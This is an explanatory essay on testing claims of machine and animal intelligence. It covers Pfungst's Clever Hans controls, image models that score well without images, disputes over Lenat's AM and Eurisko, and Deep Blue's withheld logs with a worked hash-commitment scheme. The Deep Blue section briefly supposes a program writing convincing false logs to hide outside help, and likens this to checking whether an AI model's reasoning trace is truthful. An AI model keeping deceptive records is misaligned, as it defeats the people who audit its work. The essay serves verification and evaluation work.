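Blinding means keeping information from the subject, the tester or the scorer so that it cannot influence a test's result. A control condition is a version of the test that differs in one known respect, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of that difference.

Pfungst used both in a series of experiments that began in October 1904 under Stumpf's direction. In one test, someone held up a numbered card that only Hans could see, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. They then repeated the test with the questioner looking at the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or mood.

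With von Osten himself asking the questions, Hans tapped 14 for a hidden 8, then 8 when von Osten could see the card. He tapped 8 for a hidden 4, then 4, and 17 for a hidden 10, then 10. The full results were just as lopsided:

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among several placards | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
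| Adding two numbers whispered by different people | 94% of 31 tests | 10% of 31 tests |

A horse that could read and add would have scored about the same in both columns. Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to chance.

Blinding the questioner was not always enough. When Pfungst tested Hans on the calendar, the horse gave the right day of the week for 4 dates out of 14. The man who looked after Hans was standing nearby and knew the answers for those four. Hans failed with more remote dates, which the man didn't know either. Pfungst therefore made it a rule that nobody present should know the answer.

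### Blinkers, distance and the signal

The blind tests showed that Hans needed help from someone who knew the answer, but not how the help reached him. To find out, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinkers and stood where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans strained to look round, so Pfungst separately recorded the tests in which he couldn't tell whether the horse had seen him. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he did not. Hans wore the blinkers in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

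An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how a poor control can mislead. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests when he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 tests when it was unclear whether he could. Von Osten counted the unclear cases as if Hans hadn't seen the questioner. By that method, Hans would have been right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, and sight would have seemed much less important than it was.

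Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten relaxed and his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements, as had Pfungst before he knew about them.

Pfungst tested whether Hans stopped tapping because the questioners moved, or they moved because he had stopped. Two observers used stopwatches, one to time the questioner's head movement and the other to time the horse's foot. When Pfungst or Schillings was the questioner, the head nearly always moved first. Von Osten's movements were smaller and the timings for him were poor. In only three of his six series did the head clearly move first in more than half the tests.

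Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements deliberately. When he lowered his head without leaning his body forward, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When Pfungst asked for 13 taps but stayed bent over until the 20th, Hans tapped 20 times.

Hans also became less accurate as the questioner moved farther away. Questioners normally stood within half a metre of him, and his answers stayed accurate up to about three and a half metres. He got only a third right between four and four and a half metres, and none beyond that. Von Osten did most of the questioning in these tests and thought they were about the horse's hearing, so he had no reason to change how he moved.

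Hans's supporters could still point to occasions when the horse had been right and the questioner wrong. On September 8 a visiting count, who thought it was the 7th, asked for the date, and Hans tapped eight times. Pfungst found only seven such cases on record. In four, he thought the questioner had probably been concentrating badly and had moved one or two taps late. He could not explain the other three because the records gave too little detail.

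### Pfungst plays the horse

If the explanation was right, a person who watched for the same movements should be able to do what Hans did. Pfungst tested this in the laboratory with 25 people, including young children, none of whom knew what he was looking for. Each stood beside him and concentrated on a number, and he tapped with his right hand until he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same involuntary movements as the horse's questioners.

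Pfungst stopped at the right number in 73% of 90 tests with one student. The student had some idea of what was going on, and as he grew anxious about spoiling the experiment, Pfungst's success rate fell to 20%. Schillings's results also fell, from at least 75% to 23%. In another experiment, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and Pfungst guessed the right word in 73% of 350 tests by watching their heads and eyes.

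To make sure he was not imagining these movements, Pfungst attached three levers to a subject's head, one for each direction in space. The levers traced the head's motion on a revolving drum of smoked paper and could register a tenth of a millimetre. In forty recordings from four people, the upward jerk averaged one millimetre. Pfungst took about 0.3 seconds to respond to it, the same as his estimate for the horse. He estimated that von Osten's movements were no more than a fifth of a millimetre, but he never recorded them with the apparatus.

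Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten had trained Hans to follow these signals on purpose. Von Osten had asked for a scientific investigation and turned down a theatre's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month. When the blinkers first made Hans fail, von Osten was astonished and furious with the horse, but by the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever. When Stumpf told him the results, he banned further experiments, which left some tests unfinished, and went on exhibiting the horse.

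### Models that use the wrong cue

Machine-learning researchers speak of a "Clever Hans" effect when a model gets right answers by using a cue its makers didn't intend. This is different from contamination and reward hacking.

One of the best-known early examples is a program that sorted photographs by what was in them and was very good at recognising horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) investigated why, using a method that divides the program's score for a picture among the pixels. For some horse pictures, much of the score came from a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag.

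The researchers then changed the pictures, much as Pfungst had changed what Hans could see. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the program's identification of a horse but barely affected a neural network trained on the same photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the program's answer from "car" to "horse". An ordinary accuracy test had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

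That program used long-outdated methods, but much newer models can also score well without the evidence they are supposed to use. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images and videos without providing the images or videos. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They could often work out the answer from the wording of the question, general knowledge or patterns in how people had written the test.

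Part of that retained accuracy is luck. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test with the images and 52% without them. It has kept 74% of its score, but guessing alone would have kept 36%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 45 points with the images and 27 without them, so the model has kept 60% of its score above chance. The experiment means that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model understands images, though it doesn't prove that the models ignore images when they have them.

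Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A developer could truthfully announce that this model had beaten radiologists on the benchmark, even though it could not process images.

The wording of a control test without images can change its result. Testers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse with that instruction than when it got the same questions without being told the image was missing. A tester who used only that instruction would therefore underestimate how much of the model's score didn't depend on the images.

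Some benchmark designers now include these controls from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test of image understanding, runs the models once without the image and once without the question. Medical researchers can instead cover the part of an image that should matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an earlier study in which some models identified COVID-19 from chest X-rays just as well with the lungs hidden, which suggests they were using something other than signs of the disease. An outsider can run these controls by changing a model's inputs, but dividing a score among the pixels, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, requires access to the model's internals.

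## Lenat's AM program and results nobody else could rerun

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, presented AM, a program that started from a few ideas about sets and went on to numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1742. His thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes the program over more than 300 pages and includes long extracts from its output. The later dispute was mostly about what had produced that output. Few people ever saw AM run, so critics had to work from the thesis.

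### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality. It stored each one as a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, its examples and its "worth", a number rating how promising it was. Most slots started empty. AM only chose slots and tried to fill them, but this sometimes created new concepts, which had empty slots of their own. Lenat gave it no concept of numbers or proof.

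About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided the program. According to one, if AM found very few examples of a concept, it should consider a more general version. According to another, if some but not most examples of X were also examples of Y, it should create a new concept for the overlap. Many heuristics added further tasks to a list that Lenat called the agenda.

Each task on the agenda had one or more reasons, each rated from 0 to 1000. AM combined the ratings by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so reasons rated 100 and 200 together came to about 224. It then weighted the result by the worth of the type of action (20%), the slot (30%) and the concept (50%). AM carried out the task with the highest priority, then picked the next. Lenat wrote, "This is the whole control structure!" The simplicity was a large part of the claim, because if such a plain loop could get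 from sets to number theory, mathematical discovery might need little more than a few hundred sensible rules.

In a 1977 conference paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. He made the same claim in his thesis abstract, but a later chapter has a lower figure. AM grew from about 115 concepts to about 300 before it ran out of time or memory, so about 185 were new. The "theorems" were conjectures that fitted the examples AM had tried, since it could not prove anything.

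### From divisors to Goldbach's conjecture

The main example in the thesis starts at task 65, when AM had already defined multiplication and the divisors of a number. AM worked out the divisors of 26 numbers. One heuristic favoured extreme cases, so AM next looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found 24 numbers with exactly two, such as 13, and 11 with exactly three, such as 49. To find a pattern among the numbers with three divisors, AM checked which other concepts 49 belonged to and found that it was odd and a perfect square. AM then tested both properties on the other ten numbers and found that all of them were perfect squares but not all were odd.

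AM then took the square roots of these numbers and found that every root had exactly two divisors. It calculated that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its interest rating for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call them "Primes".

Later, AM examined the ways of writing a number as a sum. Working from the number 6, it generated 17 conjectures, including that every number is the sum of two primes. This failed for 11, among others, so AM changed "always" to "usually". In task 106 it found 18 numbers that are the sum of two primes. If these were the smallest such numbers, they went no higher than 24. AM compared them with the other kinds of number it had, and every even number it had was among them except 0 and 2. It therefore printed the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, with a warning that this would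 be "cute but useless". The user told it to call this Goldbach's conjecture.

A reader can follow every step of this trace by hand, which makes it persuasive. But Lenat "touched up" the wording and printed only 9 of the 43 tasks from 65 to 107. He disclosed both changes and put an unedited excerpt in an appendix. He left out the other tasks because they were tangential or unrelated to this line of discovery, though he kept task 107, a false start, to show that AM wasn't always right. "The trace of AM's actions is what counts, not its final results," he wrote, because he wanted to show that AM chose its tasks sensibly. But nine tasks picked mainly to follow one line of discovery can't show how often AM chose well.

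The user could also influence AM by naming a concept, because one of AM's heuristics raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned. Typing "Primes" could therefore have steered AM towards primes. In another session, the user told AM to keep studying numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. AM then found a pattern among the odd ones that it had missed when left alone. A run without user input would show how much such hints contributed.

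### How AM reached numbers

AM defined numbers at task 44, before the printed example begins. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) explains how, drawing on a partial reimplementation of AM at MIT.

AM started with a test for whether two lists are equal. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, such a test can check that the first elements match and then apply itself to the rest of both lists. Without the check on the elements, the test accepts any two lists of the same length. AM made a generalisation of this kind. An operation called Canonize then compared the strict and looser tests and produced a standard form for lists of equal length by replacing every element with the symbol T, so a list of any three objects became (T T T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication for them.

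Haase objected that Lenat, by choosing the name, had supplied the connection between rows of Ts and numbers. This objection seems fairly weak, since joining two rows of Ts gives the right total whatever anyone calls them. He also found that AM used Canonize only once, for this step. Canonize could recognise only a handful of patterns fixed in advance, and it couldn't work on the concepts it had produced. This is a more serious problem, because Lenat had written that it would be unfair to give AM guidance that was useful in only one situation. Canonize came close to being that kind of guidance, and without it AM would not have reached number theory by this route.

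### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared Lenat's general description of the program with the rules and pieces of code printed in his thesis and found that the two did not match.

Lenat had described a simple loop that applied separate, uniform rules. But some of the printed rules applied only after others had failed, so they could not have worked on their own. Some other part of the program had to keep track of what had happened, and the thesis did not properly explain that part. Other rules seemed to be mixed in with the code that controlled the program.

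Some rules also used vague terms. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", and another replaced a value with a "very similar" one. Lenat defined "very few" examples as at most about one success for every twenty failures, but he never defined similarity. A computer can't act on a vague phrase, so AM must have contained code that decided what counted as similar.

These gaps affect who should get credit for the discoveries. Suppose AM reached multiplication by replacing a value with a "very similar" one. If the code allowed a thousand replacements and AM's other rules picked out the useful one, AM deserves most of the credit. If the code allowed only two, and Lenat had chosen them because they led to discoveries, most of the credit is his. The printed rule would be the same in both cases. The thesis is good evidence that a program by Lenat produced these concepts, but much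 weaker evidence that the loop and the general rules were enough to produce them. Ritchie and Hanna called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

Even an expert can't check a claim about a program from a prose description alone. Haase had rebuilt part of AM, yet his account of its discoveries differs from Lenat's. In Haase's version, AM restricted addition to primes and found that the sums were exactly the even numbers. But the sums also include odd numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. Haase may have simplified the story, or AM may have taken another route in another run. The thesis can't settle the question, but the code and a full log would.

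### What Lenat conceded

Lenat answered many of the critics' detailed points. He accepted that parts of the thesis were sloppy and confirmed several of their guesses about how the program worked. AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record of its work on the current task, so a rule could depend on what the others had tried. Several rules printed separately in the thesis were often a single large block of code in the program, so AM had about 150 rules, some very big, where the thesis listed 242. Lenat maintained that the control loop was as he had described it and that the complications were all inside the rules.

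This defends the sentence about the control structure but removes most of what made it interesting, because almost any program has a simple control structure if its author can put the complicated parts elsewhere.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's reply, appeared in the same journal issue as the critique and addressed a broader question. Lenat had already given much of the answer in *EURISKO* (1983), a paper on AM's successor. AM worked by altering short Lisp programs, and because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a useful mathematical program often produced another one. When Lenat tried the same kinds of change on heuristics, the results were nearly always useless. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematics. They thought this property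 was interesting in its own right.

Their explanation is candid and plausible, and it accounts for both AM's early success and its failure to keep making discoveries. But it moves much of the credit from the heuristics, which the thesis had emphasised, to the programming language. It also does not help an outsider check which code led to which discovery. Lenat left that part of Ritchie and Hanna's critique unanswered, though he agreed with them that the field needed better standards of reporting.

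By 1987 there was a third explanation, that programs like AM stalled because they lacked common-sense knowledge. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting results that even a blind search would find them. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had built a system that applied a set of such operations by brute force. It rediscovered concepts including addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms without altering the code of its starting concepts. These results count against both the heuristics explanation and the Lisp explanation, although Dietterich's list of them does not include primes or Goldbach's conjecture.

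One of Lenat's own experiments suggests that AM's task ratings did help. When he made AM alternate between its top-rated task and a random one, it took about twice as long to make progress, as one would expect if the random tasks contributed almost nothing. Dietterich counted AM as a success for producing new and interesting behaviour, but also as a "methodological failure", because nobody had followed up to find out why it succeeded.

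### Dividing the credit

Lenat had thought about how much of AM's work was really his own. He suggested that an idea should count as new only if neither the program's author nor its user already knew it. Otherwise the author might have unconsciously written heuristics that led to it, or the user might have steered the program towards it.

AM's best candidate for an original discovery was a definition of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 24. AM found a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat then developed a small theory about them. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity. Since Lenat hadn't known this, he is unlikely to have planted the idea. This is probably the best evidence that AM could go beyond what Lenat had put into it, although the theory was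 mostly his.

Dividing the credit became harder with Eurisko, which Lenat designed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. It became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes the national tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. Each player designed a fleet within a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, and each ship involved about fifty factors, such as armour thickness and fuel. Lenat won with a fleet he designed with Eurisko. He won again the following year, although the organisers had changed the rules.

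These wins are in one respect stronger evidence than anything in the AM thesis, because the organisers set the rules and the other players were trying their best to beat Lenat. There is little doubt that the fleets were good, but the tournament could not show who had designed them. Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, checked it in the morning, and occasionally removed errors or heuristics that looked unpromising. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

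It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Suppose Eurisko wrote a thousand design rules and Lenat deleted the 900 worst. Eurisko would have written every rule that survived, but Lenat's choices might still have made the difference between winning and losing. If the fleet would have lost with only Lenat or only Eurisko, both could be called indispensable.

Comparing fleets would be more informative than a percentage. Lenat could have entered one fleet he designed alone, one Eurisko designed without intervention, and one they designed together, spending the same number of hours on each. A fourth fleet, from another player using Eurisko, would have shown whether the program helped anyone besides its author. Even without extra fleets, others could have judged how much Lenat contributed from a log of everything he deleted.

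### The recovered code

In his thesis, Lenat gave the names and location of AM's files on a Stanford computer and told readers that "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" For years, anyone with access to that machine could in principle have rerun the program. Lenat was much more protective of Eurisko, and when people asked in later decades, he said he had kept no copy of either program.

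Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched an archive of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for the file names in Lenat's thesis and found the code for both AM and EURISKO. White_Flame (2023) explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been password-protected until Lenat's death.

The recovered AM is not exactly the 1976 program. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White_Flame warns that one of the main files is much newer than the others and that Lenat had split another in two. Stanford's library holds a printout of the code from seven months before the thesis, *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975), which could help show what changed.

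Another programmer, seveno4, has got Eurisko running on a modern version of Lenat's Lisp system. Its notes, *EURISKO*, explain how to compile and start the program but report no discoveries. White_Flame had not tried to run AM when announcing the find. The recovery has therefore made replication possible, but it has not yet confirmed any of Lenat's results.

A useful first test would be to run AM from task 1 with nobody typing and keep the whole transcript. If numbers appeared around task 44 and Goldbach's conjecture around task 106, the thesis's main account would be right. Testers could then remove one heuristic at a time to see which ones AM needed. Eurisko's Traveller wins would be harder to reconstruct, because a new run won't show what Lenat deleted each morning in 1981.

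## Deep Blue against Kasparov and the withheld logs

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The computer logged its calculations for each move, but IBM refused to release the logs when Kasparov asked for them and published them only later.

IBM's web page *Deep Blue* calls the machine the first computer system to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time limits. Kasparov won game 1, Deep Blue won games 2 and 6, and the other three were draws, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. Six games are enough to support IBM's claim, provided the machine chose its own moves.

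Six games are not enough to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Suppose two equal players each win a quarter of their games and draw the other half. The chance that one of them collects a given number of half-points in six games is then the same as the chance of getting that many heads in twelve coin tosses. Winning the match takes at least seven half-points, so each player has a 39% chance of winning. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who watched in New York, wrote in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that they thought Kasparov had played the better chess and that Deep Blue had not yet proved itself better than the best humans.

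### The odd move in game 1

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Be4 means a bishop moves to e4, and three dots before a move mean that Black played it.

In game 1, Deep Blue played Black and was losing to a pair of advanced white pawns. On move 44 it played Rd1, a rook move that did nothing to stop them. Kasparov then pushed a pawn and won.

There are two accounts of what went wrong. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's explanation that a glitch kept the computer from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, says the program fell back on a fail-safe. Rerunning the program could have shown which account was right, because a fail-safe would presumably produce the same move every time and a random choice would not.

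The forecaster Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and was so shaken that he lost game 2. Boyd (2015) repeats this theory but cautions that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play. There is little evidence for it from the time. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after game 1, and they quote an essay from later that month in which he said it was game 2 that "left a scar in my memory". He may still have worried about the move in private.

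Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, described a separate problem in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Just before the match, the team had raised the importance of king safety so far that the scores hit a fixed limit, and the program could no longer distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one. Hsu blamed this for another strange decision in game 1, which had annoyed Kasparov.

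### Two moves in game 2

Deep Blue, playing White in game 2, had the better position after 35 moves and could have won two pawns by moving its queen to b6. *Deep Blue's cheating move*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2015), reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who explained that Black would then get counterplay by advancing a pawn to e4. Most programs at the time, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns.

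Deep Blue instead exchanged a pawn with 36.axb5. After Kasparov recaptured, it played 37.Be4, putting a bishop directly in front of the pawn Black needed to advance. Strong human players would give up an immediate gain to prevent a later threat, and Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Players analysing the game on the internet soon found that he could have drawn. After 45...Qe3, White could capture a bishop with 46.Qxd6, but 46...Re8 would then let the black queen give check indefinitely. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and he agreed after thinking for five minutes.

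After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that humans might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He argued that only the world's best players could have found Be4, yet that the same machine had overlooked an "easy" draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat explained both the choice of Be4 and the missed perpetual check by the limit on how far ahead Deep Blue could search. It spent about 15 minutes on Be4 instead of its usual three. At first it ranked moving the queen to b6 highest, but the score dropped when a deeper search found what Kasparov would get in return. Be4 kept the advantage without giving him that. Deep Blue could search far enough to find all of this, but the perpetual check was a few moves too deep.

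This is a good explanation, but it does not rule out a hidden player like the Turk's. A grandmaster who intervened only at critical moments could also have produced one brilliant move and a later mistake, and might well have needed 15 minutes.

Hsu's account of the preparation helps explain the machine's style. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who trained Deep Blue, had shown the team that it can be useful to line up pieces behind a closed column and choose the best moment to open it. The team built a bonus for this into the hardware. In game 2, Deep Blue doubled its rooks on the closed a-column, then opened it with 36.axb5. The idea did come from a human, but this was legitimate because Benjamin had supplied it before the match.

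Modern programs also make the suspicious moves. Albert Silver found that three leading engines of 2015 all chose 36.axb5, although one of them, Komodo 8, rated the queen move as fine too if Be4 came next. In *Deep Blue*, an online forum post, Corbit gave a long computer analysis of the position at move 37 that also chose Be4. These results show that a program can find the moves, but not that Deep Blue's 1997 software did.

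Kasparov said in 2016 that, after much further analysis, he took back his conclusions about game 2, according to *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* on Chess.com. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he accepted that Deep Blue had not cheated but still criticised IBM's conduct.

### What Kasparov asked for and who was in charge

During the match, Kasparov asked for printouts of the computer's calculations, especially those from game 2. On Saturday, May 10, moments after offering a draw in game 5, he demanded that the game's record be sealed. Chandrasekaran (1997) reported in *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* that IBM agreed that day to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. On Sunday evening, after winning the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said that scientific journals might eventually publish portions.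 He denied that the computer had any human help during the games.

Accounts differ on what Kasparov was allowed to see. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay for *Time*, Kasparov wrote that he still had not received the "complete printouts". In 2015 Benjamin insisted in the comments under Silver's article that Kasparov had seen the logs immediately after the match. Both statements could be true if IBM showed him the logs without giving him a full copy.

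Comeau's *On the scene with Deep Blue II* names Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, as the match's chief official, responsible for the umpires and the appeals board. But Schaeffer and Plaat point out that IBM, as the sponsor, paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They do not question anyone's integrity, and they note that the arrangement did not bother Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

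Christopher Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, reviewed Hsu's memoir *Behind Deep Blue* in *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002). He says there that he was in the control room throughout the match and that no human intervened. His testimony carries considerable weight given his background, but he could vouch only for the people in that room, not for anyone who might have had a connection to the computer from elsewhere.

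Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser. He also asked to see, in advance, the logs of ten games Deep Blue had played against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present. The request was sensible because the logs would have given him a sample of the machine's normal behaviour to compare with the match. Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* quotes a team member's reply, "There are a lot of great chess players." *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reports that by October IBM had turned down the rematch and retired the machine from chess.

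Hsu later tried to arrange a rematch himself. After leaving IBM he bought the rights to the chess chip and contacted Kasparov's agent in late 1999. According to Hsu's open letter, summarised in *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), the agent ruled out a match for the world title and eventually wrote that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way". IBM was therefore not solely responsible for the lack of a rematch, although by then Kasparov could only have played a new machine.

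### Reading the published logs

IBM eventually put the logs on its website. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, prints several entries from game 5, including one for 11...h5, a pawn move that Kasparov had also cited as evidence of human help. The program searched to a certain depth, scored the leading moves in hundredths of a pawn, and then searched one step deeper:

| Search depth | Score for castling | Score for 11...h5 | Seconds elapsed |
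|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 18 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 11 |
| 9 | −3 | not listed | 39 |
| 10 | −15 | −5 | 151 |

Castling was ahead at depths 8 and 9, but its score fell at depth 10 and the pawn move 11...h5 overtook it. The program ran out of time at 178 seconds and played the pawn move. If the entry is genuine, the move came from an ordinary search in which two options scored nearly the same.

Outsiders can check parts of such a log against what spectators saw. Each entry ends with two figures that appear to be the number of moves left before the time control at move 40 and the time left on Deep Blue's clock. The clock figure was 93 minutes 19 seconds after move 18 and 63 minutes 16 seconds after move 29. That is an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds a move, close to the three minutes that Schaeffer and Plaat give as normal. With a film of the clock, outsiders could check the logged time for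 every move.

The logs could also help show whether Deep Blue had prepared or calculated its knight sacrifice in game 6, which Kasparov lost in 19 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes him as saying that the machine took "immediately", and that its team must therefore have put the move into its library of prepared openings. Hsu recalled that the program's scoring favoured the position after the sacrifice, which the team had examined about two months earlier. A prepared move needs no search, so the log entry for the sacrifice should show whether the program searched for it. Both methods were within the rules.

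Benjamin wrote that the logs show every move as the program's preferred line just before it was played. This is hard to reconcile with the designer's account of game 1, in which the computer played a move it had not chosen by analysis. Benjamin may have been thinking only of game 2, or the program may have recorded its fallback move as the preferred one. The log entry for that move, move 44, should show how the program recorded it.

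One reader answered Benjamin that IBM could have added the right moves to the logs before printing them. There is no evidence that it did, but the objection is sound. A forger could have matched the clock by copying the public times. IBM could also have easily invented the search figures, because it had the one machine that could generate realistic ones.

### Fixing a log before anyone can change it

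IBM had a fair reason not to show Kasparov the logs during the match, since he could have learned from them how the program judged positions he might reach again. A cryptographic commitment would have let IBM keep the logs secret and later prove that it had not altered them.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 came after the match, but an older relative, SHA-1, was available from 1995.

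A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Start with 0. For each number in the log, multiply the running total by 31, add the number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the entry for move 36 records a depth of 11, a score of 74 and a time of 380 seconds:

- 0 × 31 + 11 = 11
- 11 × 31 + 74 = 415
- 415 × 31 + 380 = 13,245, which leaves a remainder of 284

When Deep Blue makes its move, the operator gives the arbiter the number 284, and the arbiter writes it down. The calculation for move 37 starts from 284 instead of 0. If the entry for move 37 has a depth of 11, a score of 52 and a time of 900 seconds, the result is 224, which the arbiter also writes down.

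After the match, IBM hands over the full log and the arbiter repeats the arithmetic. If someone has changed the score for move 36 from 74 to 47, the first hash becomes 444 instead of 284. The second becomes 127 instead of 224, even though the entry for move 37 is unchanged. Engineers call such a record tamper-evident because each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can change, remove or insert one without the arbiter noticing.

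The toy hash is easy to cheat. A forger who changed the score to 47 could also change the time from 380 seconds to 220, and the hash would still be 284. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs and scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to choose changes that leave the output the same.

In a real scheme, the computer would also add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and IBM would reveal the random numbers with the log. Otherwise, if an entry contained only a few numbers, Kasparov's team could hash every plausible combination until one matched, and so learn the score during the game.

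Deep Blue made 260 moves in the match, so the arbiter would have collected 260 hashes, or about six pages of text. But IBM was paying the arbiter, so publishing each hash beside its move on the website already covering the games live would have been even better. Thousands of people could then have kept copies.

Sealing a printout works on the same principle, but it only guards against changes made after the sealing. IBM agreed to deposit the logs six days after game 2, so someone could have altered the entries for 36.axb5 and 37.Be4 in the meantime.

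Even a perfect commitment proves only that the log has not changed since the deposit, not that the entry was true when the computer wrote it. If a grandmaster had been sending in moves, a program designed to hide this could have written a convincing false entry and hashed that. The question of whether a record was true when written also arises when evaluators read an AI model's reasoning trace.

To rule this out, the arbiter would need to control what went into the machine during play and hold a hash of the program. After the match, the arbiter could pick some positions and have the same program search them again in front of both sides. The results would not be exactly the same, because Deep Blue divided its search among 512 chips, and small differences in which one finished first could affect what the others examined. It also calculated during Kasparov's turns, so a fair rerun would have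 to restore what it had stored in memory.

A different move on a second run would mean little for a close decision like 11...h5, but twenty reruns of the position before 37.Be4 would have been informative. If the program had chosen the move in eighteen of them, hardly anyone could still have claimed that it needed a human to find it. But the test required a working Deep Blue, and IBM retired it within five months of the match.

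## Google's chip-layout paper and the dispute over what counts as a replication

In June 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning program could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those that engineers took months to produce. Google put most of the program's code online. A university team ran the code and found that older methods usually did better. The Google researchers replied that the team had not run the method described in the *Nature* paper.

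### Arranging the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that the wires stay short and everything else has enough room. Engineers usually try an arrangement, wait up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate it, and try again.

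*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and adjusts itself to improve its score. The program places macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. A simpler method then positions the standard cells in clusters, and the program receives one score for the whole layout.

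The program needs tens of thousands of practice layouts, so it can't wait for commercial software to judge each one. It tries to minimise a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The wirelength of each connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the points it joins. For points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (3, 3), that is 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and λ and γ are their respective weights.

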